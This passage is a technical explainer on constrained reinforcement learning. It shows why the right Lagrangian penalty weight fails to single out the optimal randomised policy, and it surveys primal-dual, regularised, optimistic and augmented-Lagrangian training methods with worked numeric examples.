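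Real sensors and computers have finite precision, so the condition never holds exactly, but much of the benefit remains if no single state is very likely. Suppose the temperature reading has 1,000 equally likely values and the budget is 0.4005. The agent can work fast for 400 of the values, which leaves 0.0005 of the budget unused and loses 0.003 in expected reward. Without the reading, a deterministic agent would have to work slowly every time and lose about 2.4.

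## Why the right penalty weight does not identify the optimal policy

Dropping the budget and subtracting a fixed weight times the cost from the reward turns a constrained problem into an ordinary MDP. Value iteration then finds a deterministic policy that is optimal for this MDP from every state. Under mild conditions, there is a weight that gives the correct value of the constrained problem. In finite problems, however, several policies usually tie at that weight, and many of them exceed the budget or earn too little reward.

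### From a budget to a price

The Lagrangian of a constrained MDP is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi}(\mu) - \lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of cost. A policy pays it for any cost above the budget and earns a credit for any budget left unused. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is a constant and the rest is the value of a single reward, $r - \lambda c$. Bellman's equation therefore applies again:

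$$V_\lambda(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\lambda(s') \Big\}.$$

Replacing a reward and its constraints with one weighted sum is called scalarisation. The equation contains neither the budget nor the starting distribution, so they can affect the result only through $\lambda$.

In Haviv's example, with penalty weight $\lambda$, action $a$ at $y$ is worth $10 - 0.05\lambda$ per step and action $b$ is worth $20 - 0.1\lambda$. At any weight above 200, backward induction picks $a$, which is right for a process that starts at $x$. For a process that starts at $y$, the right weight is 0, and backward induction picks $b$.

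### Strong duality

Let $P^*$ be the highest reward within the budget, and let $d(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ be the best penalised score at price $\lambda$. This score is never below $P^*$. An optimal admissible policy costs at most $b$, so the penalty term cannot lower its score, and the maximum over all policies is at least as high. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on $P^*$. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

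$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} d(\lambda) = P^*.$$

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for discounted problems with bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy stays strictly below the budget. The result is not obvious, because duality theorems usually require a concave problem, and the expected reward is not concave in the action probabilities.

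Their proof uses the curve of best reward against budget. Suppose one policy is optimal for a budget $b_1$ and another for $b_2$. The average of their occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, which earns the average of the two rewards and stays within the average of the two budgets. The curve is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch it at the actual budget without ever falling below it. The slope of that line is an optimal penalty weight.

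The optimal penalty weight is thus the rate at which the best reward rises with the budget. In the two-state problem with a shared budget, that rate is 10 up to a budget of 0.5, and 6 from there to 1. The optimal weight is therefore 10 for a budget of 0.3 and 6 for a budget of 0.7. At 0.5, where the rate changes, every weight from 6 to 10 is optimal.

The optimal penalty weight $\lambda^*$ is bounded if some policy stays strictly below the budget. If that policy earns $v$ and leaves $\xi$ of the budget unused, its score at $\lambda^*$ is $v + \lambda^*\xi$. This score cannot exceed $P^*$, so $\lambda^* \le (P^* - v)/\xi$. Haviv's example has no such policy from $x$, and every penalty weight from 200 upward is optimal there.

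In a finite discounted problem, an optimal penalty weight exists even without the condition, because the problem is a linear program. With continuous actions, there may be none. Suppose an agent chooses an effort $x$ between 0 and 1, which earns a reward of $\sqrt{x}$ and uses $x$ of its budget. If the budget is 0, the agent must choose $x = 0$ and earns nothing. For any penalty weight $\lambda \ge 1/2$, the penalised score $\sqrt{x} - \lambda x$ has a maximum of $1/(4\lambda)$. This upper bound on the achievable reward approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows, but no finite $\lambda$ makes it zero.

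Paternain and colleagues also show that restricting the policies to those a neural network can represent loses little optimality if the network can closely approximate any policy. If the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the original policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.1.

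They conclude that solving the dual problem solves the constrained one. Doing so gives the optimal value $P^*$, but not always an optimal policy.

### The correct price with the wrong policy

In the single decision between working fast (reward 10, cost 1) and working slowly (reward 4, cost 0), the budget was 0.4 and the best policy worked fast with probability 0.4, for a reward of 6.4. At price $\lambda$, working fast scores $10 - \lambda$ and working slowly scores 4, so

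$$d(\lambda) = \max(10 - \lambda,\; 4) + 0.4\lambda.$$

| Price | Best policy at that price | Its reward | Its cost | Upper bound $d(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | always fast | 10 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 5.9 | always fast | 10 | 1 | 6.46 |
| 6 | any mixture | 4 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 6.4 |
| 6.1 | always slow | 4 | 0 | 6.44 |
| 8 | always slow | 4 | 0 | 7.2 |

The optimal penalty weight is 6, and its bound of 6.4 equals the best constrained reward. At this weight, both actions and every mixture of them score 4 before the budget term is added. A solver for ordinary MDPs picks one action, so it returns either "always fast", which uses 2.5 times the budget, or "always slow", which has a reward of only 4, depending on its rule for ties or on a rounding error.

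Tuning the penalty weight by hand doesn't help either. The cost of the best policy jumps from 1 to 0 as the weight passes 6, and no weight makes a cost of 0.4 the only possible result.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right penalty weight solves the constrained problem "the scalarization fallacy". Every penalised problem has a deterministic optimal policy, so if every optimal policy at the right weight also solved the constrained problem, a constrained MDP would never need a randomised policy. But in finite problems, every optimal stationary policy randomises for all except finitely many binding budgets. The penalised problem at the right weight therefore usually has several tied optimal policies, not all of which solve the constrained problem.

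Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that is optimal under the constraint is also optimal for the penalised problem at the optimal penalty weight. But the penalised problem may also have optimal policies that are not optimal under the constraint.

Complementary slackness is the condition that separates them:

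$$\lambda^*\,\big(V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - b\big) = 0.$$

An admissible policy that maximises the penalised score at $\lambda^*$ is optimal if, in addition, either $\lambda^*$ is zero or the policy uses the whole budget. The penalty term is then zero, so the policy's reward equals $d(\lambda^*)$, which is $P^*$. In the example $\lambda^*$ is 6, so the cost must be exactly 0.4. Of the policies tied for the highest penalised score, only the one that works fast with probability 0.4 has that cost. "Always slow" is admissible and also maximises the penalised score, but its cost is below 0.4, so it is not optimal.

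*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes the same test as a game in which a second player sees the policy and then chooses the penalty weight $\lambda$ to minimize the Lagrangian. For "always slow", the Lagrangian is $4 + 0.4\lambda$, which the second player reduces to 4 by setting $\lambda = 0$. For "always fast", it is $10 - 0.6\lambda$, which falls without limit as $\lambda$ rises. For the mixture with probability 0.4, it is 6.4 whatever the value of $\lambda$.

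Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, with a real opponent. Every strategy ties on average against a player who chooses uniformly at random, but only the uniform strategy cannot be exploited.

With a single limit, a planner can get an optimal policy by randomising between two tied policies. Solving the penalised problem with weights just above and just below the optimal penalty weight usually finds them, one with a cost $c_1$ below the budget $b$ and one with a cost $c_2$ above it. The planner chooses the second policy at the start with probability $(b - c_1)/(c_2 - c_1)$, and the first otherwise, so that the expected cost equals the budget. This requires knowing the costs of both policies as well as the optimal penalty weight.

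In the Left/Right example, different optimal policies can share the same optimal penalty weight. With $\gamma = 0$, moving from Left scores $1 - \lambda$ and staying scores 0, so the optimal weight is $\lambda = 1$ whenever the process starts at Left with a probability between one half and one. Over that range, the optimal probability of staying varies from 0 to almost 1, and only complementary slackness distinguishes the optimal policies.

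### The monitoring problem

In the fast-or-slow decision, someone who knows the right penalty weight needs only one more number, the probability of choosing fast, to determine the optimal policy. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues constructed a problem in which the optimal penalty weights don't rule out any policy.

An agent moves between a base $R_0$ and two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either return to the base or stay. Its goal is to maximize the long-run fraction of time it spends at the base while spending at least one third of its time in each region.

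Since the regions require two thirds of the time, the base can have at most one third. The agent can reach this maximum by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability in every state, which gives each state one third of the time. A deterministic policy with memory can do the same by repeating the route $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$.

The penalised problem has one weight for each requirement. Its reward per step is 1 at the base, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$, minus the constant $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)/3$ in every state.

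| Weights | Best behaviour in the penalised problem | Outcome in the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| different | never visit the region with the lower weight in the long run | misses one requirement |
| equal, below 1 | spend half the time at the base | misses at least one requirement |
| equal, above 1 | never go back to the base in the long run | can meet both requirements on average, but earns 0 |
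| both exactly 1 | anything | undetermined |

With both weights at 1, every step earns the same whatever the agent does, so all policies score $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. This is the correct optimal value, so strong duality holds and these are the optimal weights. But in the penalised problem, the uniform policy scores the same as a policy that stays in $R_1$ forever. Complementary slackness also requires the agent to spend exactly one third of its time in each region, but this only restates the original requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that picking an optimal policy from the tied ones here is the same task as solving the constrained problem from scratch.

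They do not discuss equal weights above 1. For those weights, an agent that flips a coin at the start and then stays in one region forever is optimal. It meets both requirements on average, although each run misses one of them. But it spends no time at the base in the long run, so it is far from optimal for the constrained problem.

### When a penalty is enough

If the penalised problem has only one optimal policy at the optimal penalty weight, that policy must solve the constrained problem, because every solution of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised problem at that weight. This happens in the two-state problem with a budget of 0.5, where the penalised problem has only one optimal policy for any weight strictly between 6 and 10.

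The curve of best reward against budget explains the difference from the fast-or-slow decision. In a finite problem with one limit, this curve is made of straight pieces joined at corners. If the budget is at a corner, a range of penalty weights is optimal, and for any weight inside that range the corner is the only best point on the curve. If the budget is inside a straight piece, only one weight is optimal, and all points on that piece tie at that weight. For example, if the budget in the two-state problem falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the only optimal weight is 10, and both actions in $s_1$ then have the same penalized reward.

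With continuous actions and diminishing returns, the curve can have no straight segments, and a penalty then works for more than a few special budgets. In the effort example, the optimal penalty weight for a budget of 0.25 is 1. The function $\sqrt{x} - x$ has its only maximum at $x = 0.25$, so solving the penalised problem gives the optimal effort for that budget.

Even if a penalised problem has only one optimal policy and that policy respects the limit, it may not be optimal for the constrained problem. With a penalty weight of 8, "always slow" is the only optimum of the penalised fast-or-slow decision and stays within the limit, but it earns a reward of 4 when 6.4 is possible. Such a policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if it also reaches the limit exactly or the penalty weight is zero.

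An engineer can use the unused budget to bound how much reward a policy loses compared with the best admissible policy. Suppose a policy maximises the penalised reward at penalty weight $\lambda$ and leaves an amount $\xi$ of the budget unused. Any other admissible policy can use at most $\xi$ more of the budget, so it can earn at most $\lambda\xi$ more reward. For "always slow" at a weight of 6, the bound is $6 \times 0.4 = 2.4$, which is exactly what the policy loses. If the unused amount is small, the engineer may reasonably keep the deterministic policy and ignore the tie.

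### The reward hypothesis

The failure of scalarisation bears on the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If so, a constraint would only be a convenient way to express a goal that some reward could express just as well.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with such constraints. The argument covers all rewards that depend on the current state and action, not only weighted sums of the original reward and cost. Any such reward has an optimal deterministic policy, so none can make a randomised policy the only optimal one. The post also considers a looser reading of the hypothesis, as advice to focus research on single-reward problems. It partly endorses this advice because some single-reward methods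 carry over to constrained problems.

Constrained MDPs belong to a larger class called convex MDPs, in which the agent minimises a convex function of the occupancy measure. Examples include imitating a demonstrator by matching how often it visits each state, and exploring by visiting all states as evenly as possible. Suppose the agent's only goal in the monitoring problem is to visit the three states equally often. For any ordinary reward on these states, some deterministic policy is optimal, and such a policy either alternates between two states or stays in one, so no ordinary reward makes equal visits the only optimal behaviour.

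Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which goals a reward can express. They describe a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward based only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may also vary from step to step, can express the ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

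- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: if $A$ ranks above $B$, then mixing each with the same third distribution $C$, in the same proportion, does not reverse the order.
- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor.

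The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. Bowling and colleagues show that a constrained MDP can violate the independence axiom. In their example, an agent moves left (L) or right (R) twice. The goal is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of a second reward at zero or above.

| Distribution | Expected first reward | Expected second reward | Admissible |
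|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: RL or RR with equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| $B$: LL | 1 | −1 | no |
| half $A$, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| half $B$, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

$A$ ranks above $B$ because $B$ is inadmissible. After mixing with RR, both are admissible and the order reverses.

Haviv's example violates the same axiom, independence, which requires that a branch common to both options not affect the choice between them. Under the limit of 0.125, chain 3 ranks above chain 2 when each is taken alone. When each is mixed equally with chain 1, the mixture with chain 3 violates the limit, so the order reverses. Bellman's principle fails in this example because the common branch, chain 1, affects the choice between chains 2 and 3.

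Bowling and colleagues say that continuity can fail as well, although their example treats the history RR as inadmissible even though its second reward of 1 satisfies the constraint. Continuity does fail in the fast-or-slow decision, where working fast with probability 0.4 is best, "always slow" is worse, and "always fast" ranks last because it is inadmissible. Mixing any amount of "always fast" into the best policy exceeds the budget, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as "always slow".

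Under a limit on a total, such as a cap on a company's emissions, how much one machine may emit depends on how much the others emit. Someone who accepts the axioms as a definition of rational goals could still take the violations as an objection to expected constraints, much as Haviv did.

### Letting the reward change or enlarging the state

Defenders of the single reward can reply that the reward can change and that the state may contain more information. If the penalty weight changes in response to the policy, as in the game with the second player, that player cannot lower the score of the constrained optimum. The reward can also change in convex MDPs. In the task of visiting three states equally often, for instance, the reward for a state can fall whenever that state gets more than a third of the visits. The agent has an ordinary reward at each moment, but none of these rewards describes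 the goal on its own.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every combination of weights, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do. During use, a fixed rule updates the weights after every block of steps. For the monitoring problem, the rule is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda_i - \eta\,\big(\text{share of the block spent in } R_i - \tfrac13\big)\Big\},$$

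where $\eta$ is a step size. As long as $\lambda_i$ stays above zero, it records how far the agent has fallen behind its requirement for region $i$. Once the shortfall is large enough, the agent goes to that region and stays until it has caught up. The weights thus act as a memory, and the agent alternates between policies none of which would meet the requirements on its own.

They prove that the long-run averages along the run satisfy the requirements with probability one. The expected average reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far a requirement's reward can be from its required level in one step. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds all the requirements, and that the average over a block is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. In a simulation of the monitoring problem with 1,000 blocks of ten steps, the agent kept switching between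 leaving $R_1$ at once and staying there, but it spent one third of its time in $R_1$ overall.

In a larger simulation, an agent moved continuously in a square and had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The main reward was zero everywhere, so the experiment tested only whether the agent met the requirements, not how much reward it gave up to do so.

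The method needs time to make up for shortfalls, and a run with a single fast-or-slow decision doesn't provide any. But an operator who faces the same decision repeatedly can carry the weight over from one run to the next. The weight then fluctuates around 6, and the agent works fast in about 40% of the runs. The current weight determines each choice, so the agent doesn't need to choose at random.

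A larger state does not, however, make an expected constraint expressible as a reward. The independence axiom already applies to complete histories, so adding memory cannot repair a violation. Suppose some score $u$, which may depend on the whole history, expressed the goal in the fast-or-slow decision. It would need $u(\text{fast}) < u(\text{slow})$, because "always fast" is inadmissible, and also

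$$0.4\,u(\text{fast}) + 0.6\,u(\text{slow}) > u(\text{slow}),$$

because the mixture is better than "always slow". The second inequality implies $u(\text{fast}) > u(\text{slow})$, which contradicts the first.

The enlarged problems succeed because they put the constraint somewhere other than in the reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues put it in the rule that updates the weights, while the dynamic program that assigns a budget to each possible next state restricts which budgets the agent may assign. An almost-sure constraint can be expressed exactly as an infinite penalty on the enlarged state. This brings it closer to a single reward, but the infinite penalty still violates the continuity axiom.

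## What this means for training algorithms

The right penalty weight does not single out the optimal policy, yet most training algorithms for constrained problems work by adjusting that weight. Primal-dual training changes the policy (the primal variable) and the Lagrange multiplier (the dual variable) together, by repeating two steps:

1. Improve the policy for the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, with any method for ordinary reinforcement learning.
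2. Estimate the policy's expected cost and update the multiplier, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,\big(V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - b\big)\big\}.$$

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, so nobody has to guess the multiplier's value. The multiplier may well end up near its optimal value, but the policy often doesn't end up near an optimal policy.

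### Why the policy swings between extremes

In the fast-or-slow decision (rewards 10 and 4, costs 1 and 0, budget 0.4), the best policy works fast with probability 0.4 and the optimal multiplier is 6. Suppose that the first step finds the best policy for the current multiplier and that $\eta = 1$. Starting from a multiplier of 5.7, training goes as follows:

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy at that multiplier | Its cost | Next multiplier |
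|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | always fast | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 6.3 | always slow | 0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | always fast | 1 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | always slow | 0 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 6.1 | always slow | 0 | 5.7 |

The cycle repeats every five rounds, and none of its policies is optimal. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 6, but the policy still jumps between extremes.

Changing the policy gradually does not fix this. Let $p$ be the probability of working fast, and suppose that each round adds $\eta(6-\lambda)$ to $p$ and $\eta(p-0.4)$ to $\lambda$. These are small steps along the gradients of the Lagrangian. While $p$ is above 0.4, $\lambda$ keeps rising. By the time $p$ falls back to 0.4, $\lambda$ is well above 6, so $p$ keeps falling. Every step is perpendicular to the line from the current point $(p,\lambda)$ to the optimum $(0.4, 6)$, so by Pythagoras' theorem it multiplies the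 squared distance to the optimum by $1+\eta^2$. The pair spirals outwards until $p$ hits 0 or 1.

Csaba Szepesvári simulated an even simpler case in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, with one state and two actions. The goal is to make $x$, the probability of the first action, as small as possible while keeping it at least 1/2, so the optimum is $x = 1/2$ with a multiplier of 1. He updated $x$ and the multiplier at different speeds, using a step size of $1/k$ at update $k$ for the slower variable and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the faster one. Only the slower variable converged to its optimal value. When the policy was slower, $x$ settled at 1/2 after some oscillation. When the multiplier was slower, it converged, but $x$ kept swinging between 0 and 1, the two deterministic policies.

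The fast variable can reach its best response before the slow one has moved much. A fast policy responds to a multiplier just below 1 with $x = 0$ and to one just above 1 with $x = 1$, so it doesn't settle in between. A fast multiplier rises steeply when $x$ drops below 1/2 and falls towards zero when $x$ is above 1/2, which pushes a slow policy back to 1/2 from both sides.

Szepesvári remarked in 2020 that nearly all papers on two-timescale constrained learning had updated the multiplier more slowly than the policy. He recommended updating the multiplier faster instead, but had seen no complete analysis of that approach. He was also worried that convergence was slow even in this tiny example.

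### Averaging the policies from training

In the table above, two of the five policies are "always fast". An agent that draws one of the five at random therefore works fast with probability 0.4, which is optimal. This works in general because of the multiplier's update rule. Each round raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta$ times the excess cost, so adding up $T$ rounds gives

$$\text{average cost} - b \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\, T}.$$

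As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess tends to zero, even if every second policy breaks the limit.

Early guarantees for primal-dual training were for averaged iterates. The usual point of comparison is NPG-PD, a 2020 method that updates the policy by natural policy gradient (a gradient step that accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities). *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) classes NPG-PD's guarantee as an averaged-iterate result, proved for one constraint and exact gradients.

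In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to mixtures because they require storing every policy from training, and because the policy drawn from the mixture may exceed the limit by a wide margin.

Linear programming reduces the number of policies that must be stored. Given the measured reward and costs of each stored policy, it finds the weights that maximise the average reward while keeping the average costs within the limits. With $K$ limits, $K+1$ of the stored policies are again enough. The risk from drawing a policy at random remains, and errors in the measured costs affect the weights.

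The designer also can't combine the policies into one by averaging their action probabilities. In the earlier example, doing so put the machine over its budget. Averaging the parameters of neural networks is even less reliable. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that finding a single set of parameters for the average policy is itself a hard problem.

In practice, people often keep just one policy. If they keep the last one, the result depends on when training stopped. If they keep the best one that stays within the limit, they get "always slow" in the example above, which earns 4 instead of 6.4.

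### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

A single policy can be the right one if the penalised problem has only one optimum for each multiplier. Adding a bonus for randomness achieves this. The usual bonus is a weight $\tau$ times the entropy, which for two actions is $-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ and is largest at $p = 1/2$. The best policy in the fast-or-slow decision is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 6)/\tau}}.$$

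As $\lambda$ rises, $p$ now falls smoothly instead of jumping from 1 to 0. It equals 0.4 when $\lambda = 6 + 0.405\,\tau$. A small $\tau$ makes the curve very steep, however, so a small error in the multiplier can change the policy a great deal:

| Entropy weight $\tau$ | Multiplier that gives 0.4 | $p$ if the multiplier is 0.1 too low | $p$ if it is 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.405 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
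| 0.1 | 6.041 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 6.004 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

A large $\tau$ makes training less sensitive to errors but usually lowers the reward. In the two-state problem with a budget of 0.5, the optimal policy takes the risky action only in $s_1$ and earns 5. With $\tau = 1$, the agent takes it with probability 0.88 in $s_1$ and 0.12 in $s_2$, and earns about 4.76.

Ding, Wei, Zhang and Ribeiro built an algorithm on this idea in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023). Their regularised policy gradient primal-dual method, RPG-PD, updates both variables at the same speed:

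$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\, Q_t(s,a)}, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \Big[(1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda_t + \eta\,\big(V_c^{\pi_t}(\mu) - b\big)\Big].$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi_t$, for the reward $r - \lambda_t c - \tau\log\pi_t$. The square brackets denote clipping the multiplier to a fixed interval. The method also keeps every action probability above a small minimum. The factor $1-\eta\tau$ pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero each round, which damps its oscillation.

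This pull has a side effect. At a point where the multiplier no longer changes, the update rule gives

$$V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - b = \tau\lambda,$$

so the policy exceeds the budget by $\tau$ times the multiplier. With $\tau = 0.01$, the agent in the fast-or-slow decision ends up working fast with probability 0.46 instead of 0.4, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the probability is about 0.97. The theory assumes rewards of at most 1. Dividing the rewards by 10 lowers the optimal multiplier to 0.6, and the excess at $\tau = 0.1$ is then only about 0.06. But whatever the scale, a designer who wants the final policy to respect the limit has to train with a somewhat smaller budget. Ding and colleagues prove that, with a suitable safety margin, the policies of RPG-PD eventually stay within the original limit and lose little reward.

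Their main guarantee for RPG-PD concerns the last iterate. With $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^4$ and $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$, the current policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^6}\log^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the number of rounds by at least 64. The bound hardly depends on the number of states and actions. It also holds for policies that are simple functions of given features, if these features can represent the values with an error of order $\varepsilon^8$. This condition is severe, since for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the error must be one part in a hundred million, up to a constant factor.

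### Optimistic gradients

Another way to stop the spiral is to look ahead. The algorithm takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to step from the original point. In the fast-or-slow decision, each step then multiplies the squared distance to the optimum by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ instead of $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, 500 look-ahead steps shrink the distance to about a twelfth of its initial value, whereas 500 plain steps would make it twelve times as large if $p$ had no bounds.

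Optimistic methods save half of the gradient computations by reusing the previous gradient for the trial step. Ding and colleagues' version, OPG-PD, keeps a second policy $\hat\pi$ and a second multiplier $\hat\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi_{t+1} = \big[\hat\pi_t + \eta\, Q_t\big], \quad \pi_{t+1} = \big[\hat\pi_{t+1} + \eta\, Q_t\big], \qquad \hat\lambda_{t+1} = \big[\hat\lambda_t + \eta\, e_t\big], \quad \lambda_{t+1} = \big[\hat\lambda_{t+1} + \eta\, e_t\big].$$

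Here $e_t = V_c^{\pi_t}(\mu) - b$ is the excess cost, and $Q_t$ no longer contains an entropy term. The square brackets mean that the value inside is replaced by the nearest valid action probabilities or multiplier.

Without regularisation there is no bias, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, far fewer than the bound for RPG-PD. However, the constant in this bound depends on the problem and can be very large. The proof also requires that any given state is visited equally often under all optimal policies, and that the process can start in any state.

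Ding and colleagues tested both algorithms on a random constrained MDP with a discount factor of 0.9, small enough for a linear program to find the best reward, 8.16. They used a step size of 0.1 for every method. NPG-PD oscillated, and its last policy broke the limit. A method that adjusts the multiplier with a PID feedback controller did not oscillate but earned much less than the optimum. RPG-PD, with $\tau = 0.08$, oscillated at first and then settled slightly below the best reward. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and reached 8.16. Three older methods, which took 20 policy steps for each of 53 multiplier updates, also oscillated.

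For RPG-PD, $\tau$ values of 0.1 and 0.05 damped the oscillation, but at 0.01 the cost kept swinging. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 made these swings less frequent and gave the best reward of all the RPG-PD settings tested, but slowed convergence. When the limit was tightened by a safety margin of 0.1, both new algorithms ended strictly within the original limit. These results come from a single random problem with one fixed seed, so they show that the algorithms can behave as the theory predicts, but not how often they do so in larger problems.

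### Faster rates and the starting distribution

Many last-iterate guarantees assume coverage, meaning that the process starts in every state with positive probability. In an ordinary MDP, a designer can arrange this by training from random starting states, because a uniformly optimal policy exists. In a constrained MDP, doing so changes the problem. Suppose that in the Left/Right example, with $\gamma = 0$, actual runs start at Left with probability 0.8, but the designer trains with equal probabilities. The best policy in training always moves. In actual runs, its expected cost is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which exceeds the budget of 0.

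The October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues removes the coverage assumption. Their algorithm is based on dual descent, which solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely for the current multiplier before each multiplier update. It also shrinks the multiplier a little at each update, as RPG-PD does, and computes the final policy afresh from the final multiplier. This last step would be useless without entropy regularisation, because several policies could then tie for optimal under that multiplier.

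Solving the inner problem each time takes a lot of computation, so they show that a fixed number of policy steps, even one, is enough. A small change in the multiplier changes the best policy only slightly, so a single step from the previous policy can stay close to it. If the initial policy is accurate, each further policy step roughly squares the remaining error. With $K$ policy steps per multiplier update, the number of gradient evaluations is of order $1/\varepsilon^{2+3/2^K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

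| Method | Gradient evaluations | Growth in work when $\varepsilon$ halves |
|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 times |
| one policy step per multiplier update | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 times |
| the same, from an accurate initial policy | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times |
| inner problem solved accurately each time | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

The last three rows are Lu and colleagues' own results, which hold for several constraints at once. On a problem with a single decision between two actions, their algorithm with one policy step per update converged, while NPG-PD oscillated. Lu and colleagues list RPG-PD among the methods that need coverage, but Ding and colleagues say it does not.

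These rates describe how the work grows, but the constants are discouraging. One of the theorems prescribes a multiplier step size of $\tau(1-\gamma)^3/m$ for $m$ constraints. With one constraint, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the step size is one ten-millionth. Anyone who uses such an algorithm on a large problem will choose a bigger step, which the proof doesn't cover.

### A quadratic penalty on the violation

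Entropy makes the optimum unique but shifts it. The augmented Lagrangian, a classical tool of constrained optimisation, avoids the shift by penalising the square of the violation as well. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, apply it to reinforcement learning. For one cost limit and a penalty parameter $\kappa$, the policy maximises

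$$V_r^{\pi}(\mu) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\max\Big\{0,\; V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - b + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\Big\}^2,$$

and the multiplier then changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\max\Big\{V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - b,\; -\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

In the fast-or-slow decision, the best policy at multiplier $\lambda$ works fast with probability $0.4 + (6-\lambda)/\kappa$, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At the optimal multiplier of 6, the result is exactly 0.4. With $\kappa = 10$, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier shifts the probability by only 0.01. Near the optimum, each update halves the error in the multiplier:

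| Round | $\lambda$, starting at 0 | $p$ | $\lambda$, starting at 12 | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.475 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 0.44 | 6.5 | 0.35 |

The maximisation is harder than before because the square applies to the policy's total expected cost and cannot be split into penalties for single steps. The effective penalty per unit of cost is $\lambda + \kappa\,(V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - b)$, or zero if this is negative, so it changes whenever the policy does. Value iteration with a fixed reward cannot account for this change, but a policy gradient method can recompute the penalty after every policy update. The reward therefore depends on the policy, as in the game against a second player who chooses the penalty weight.

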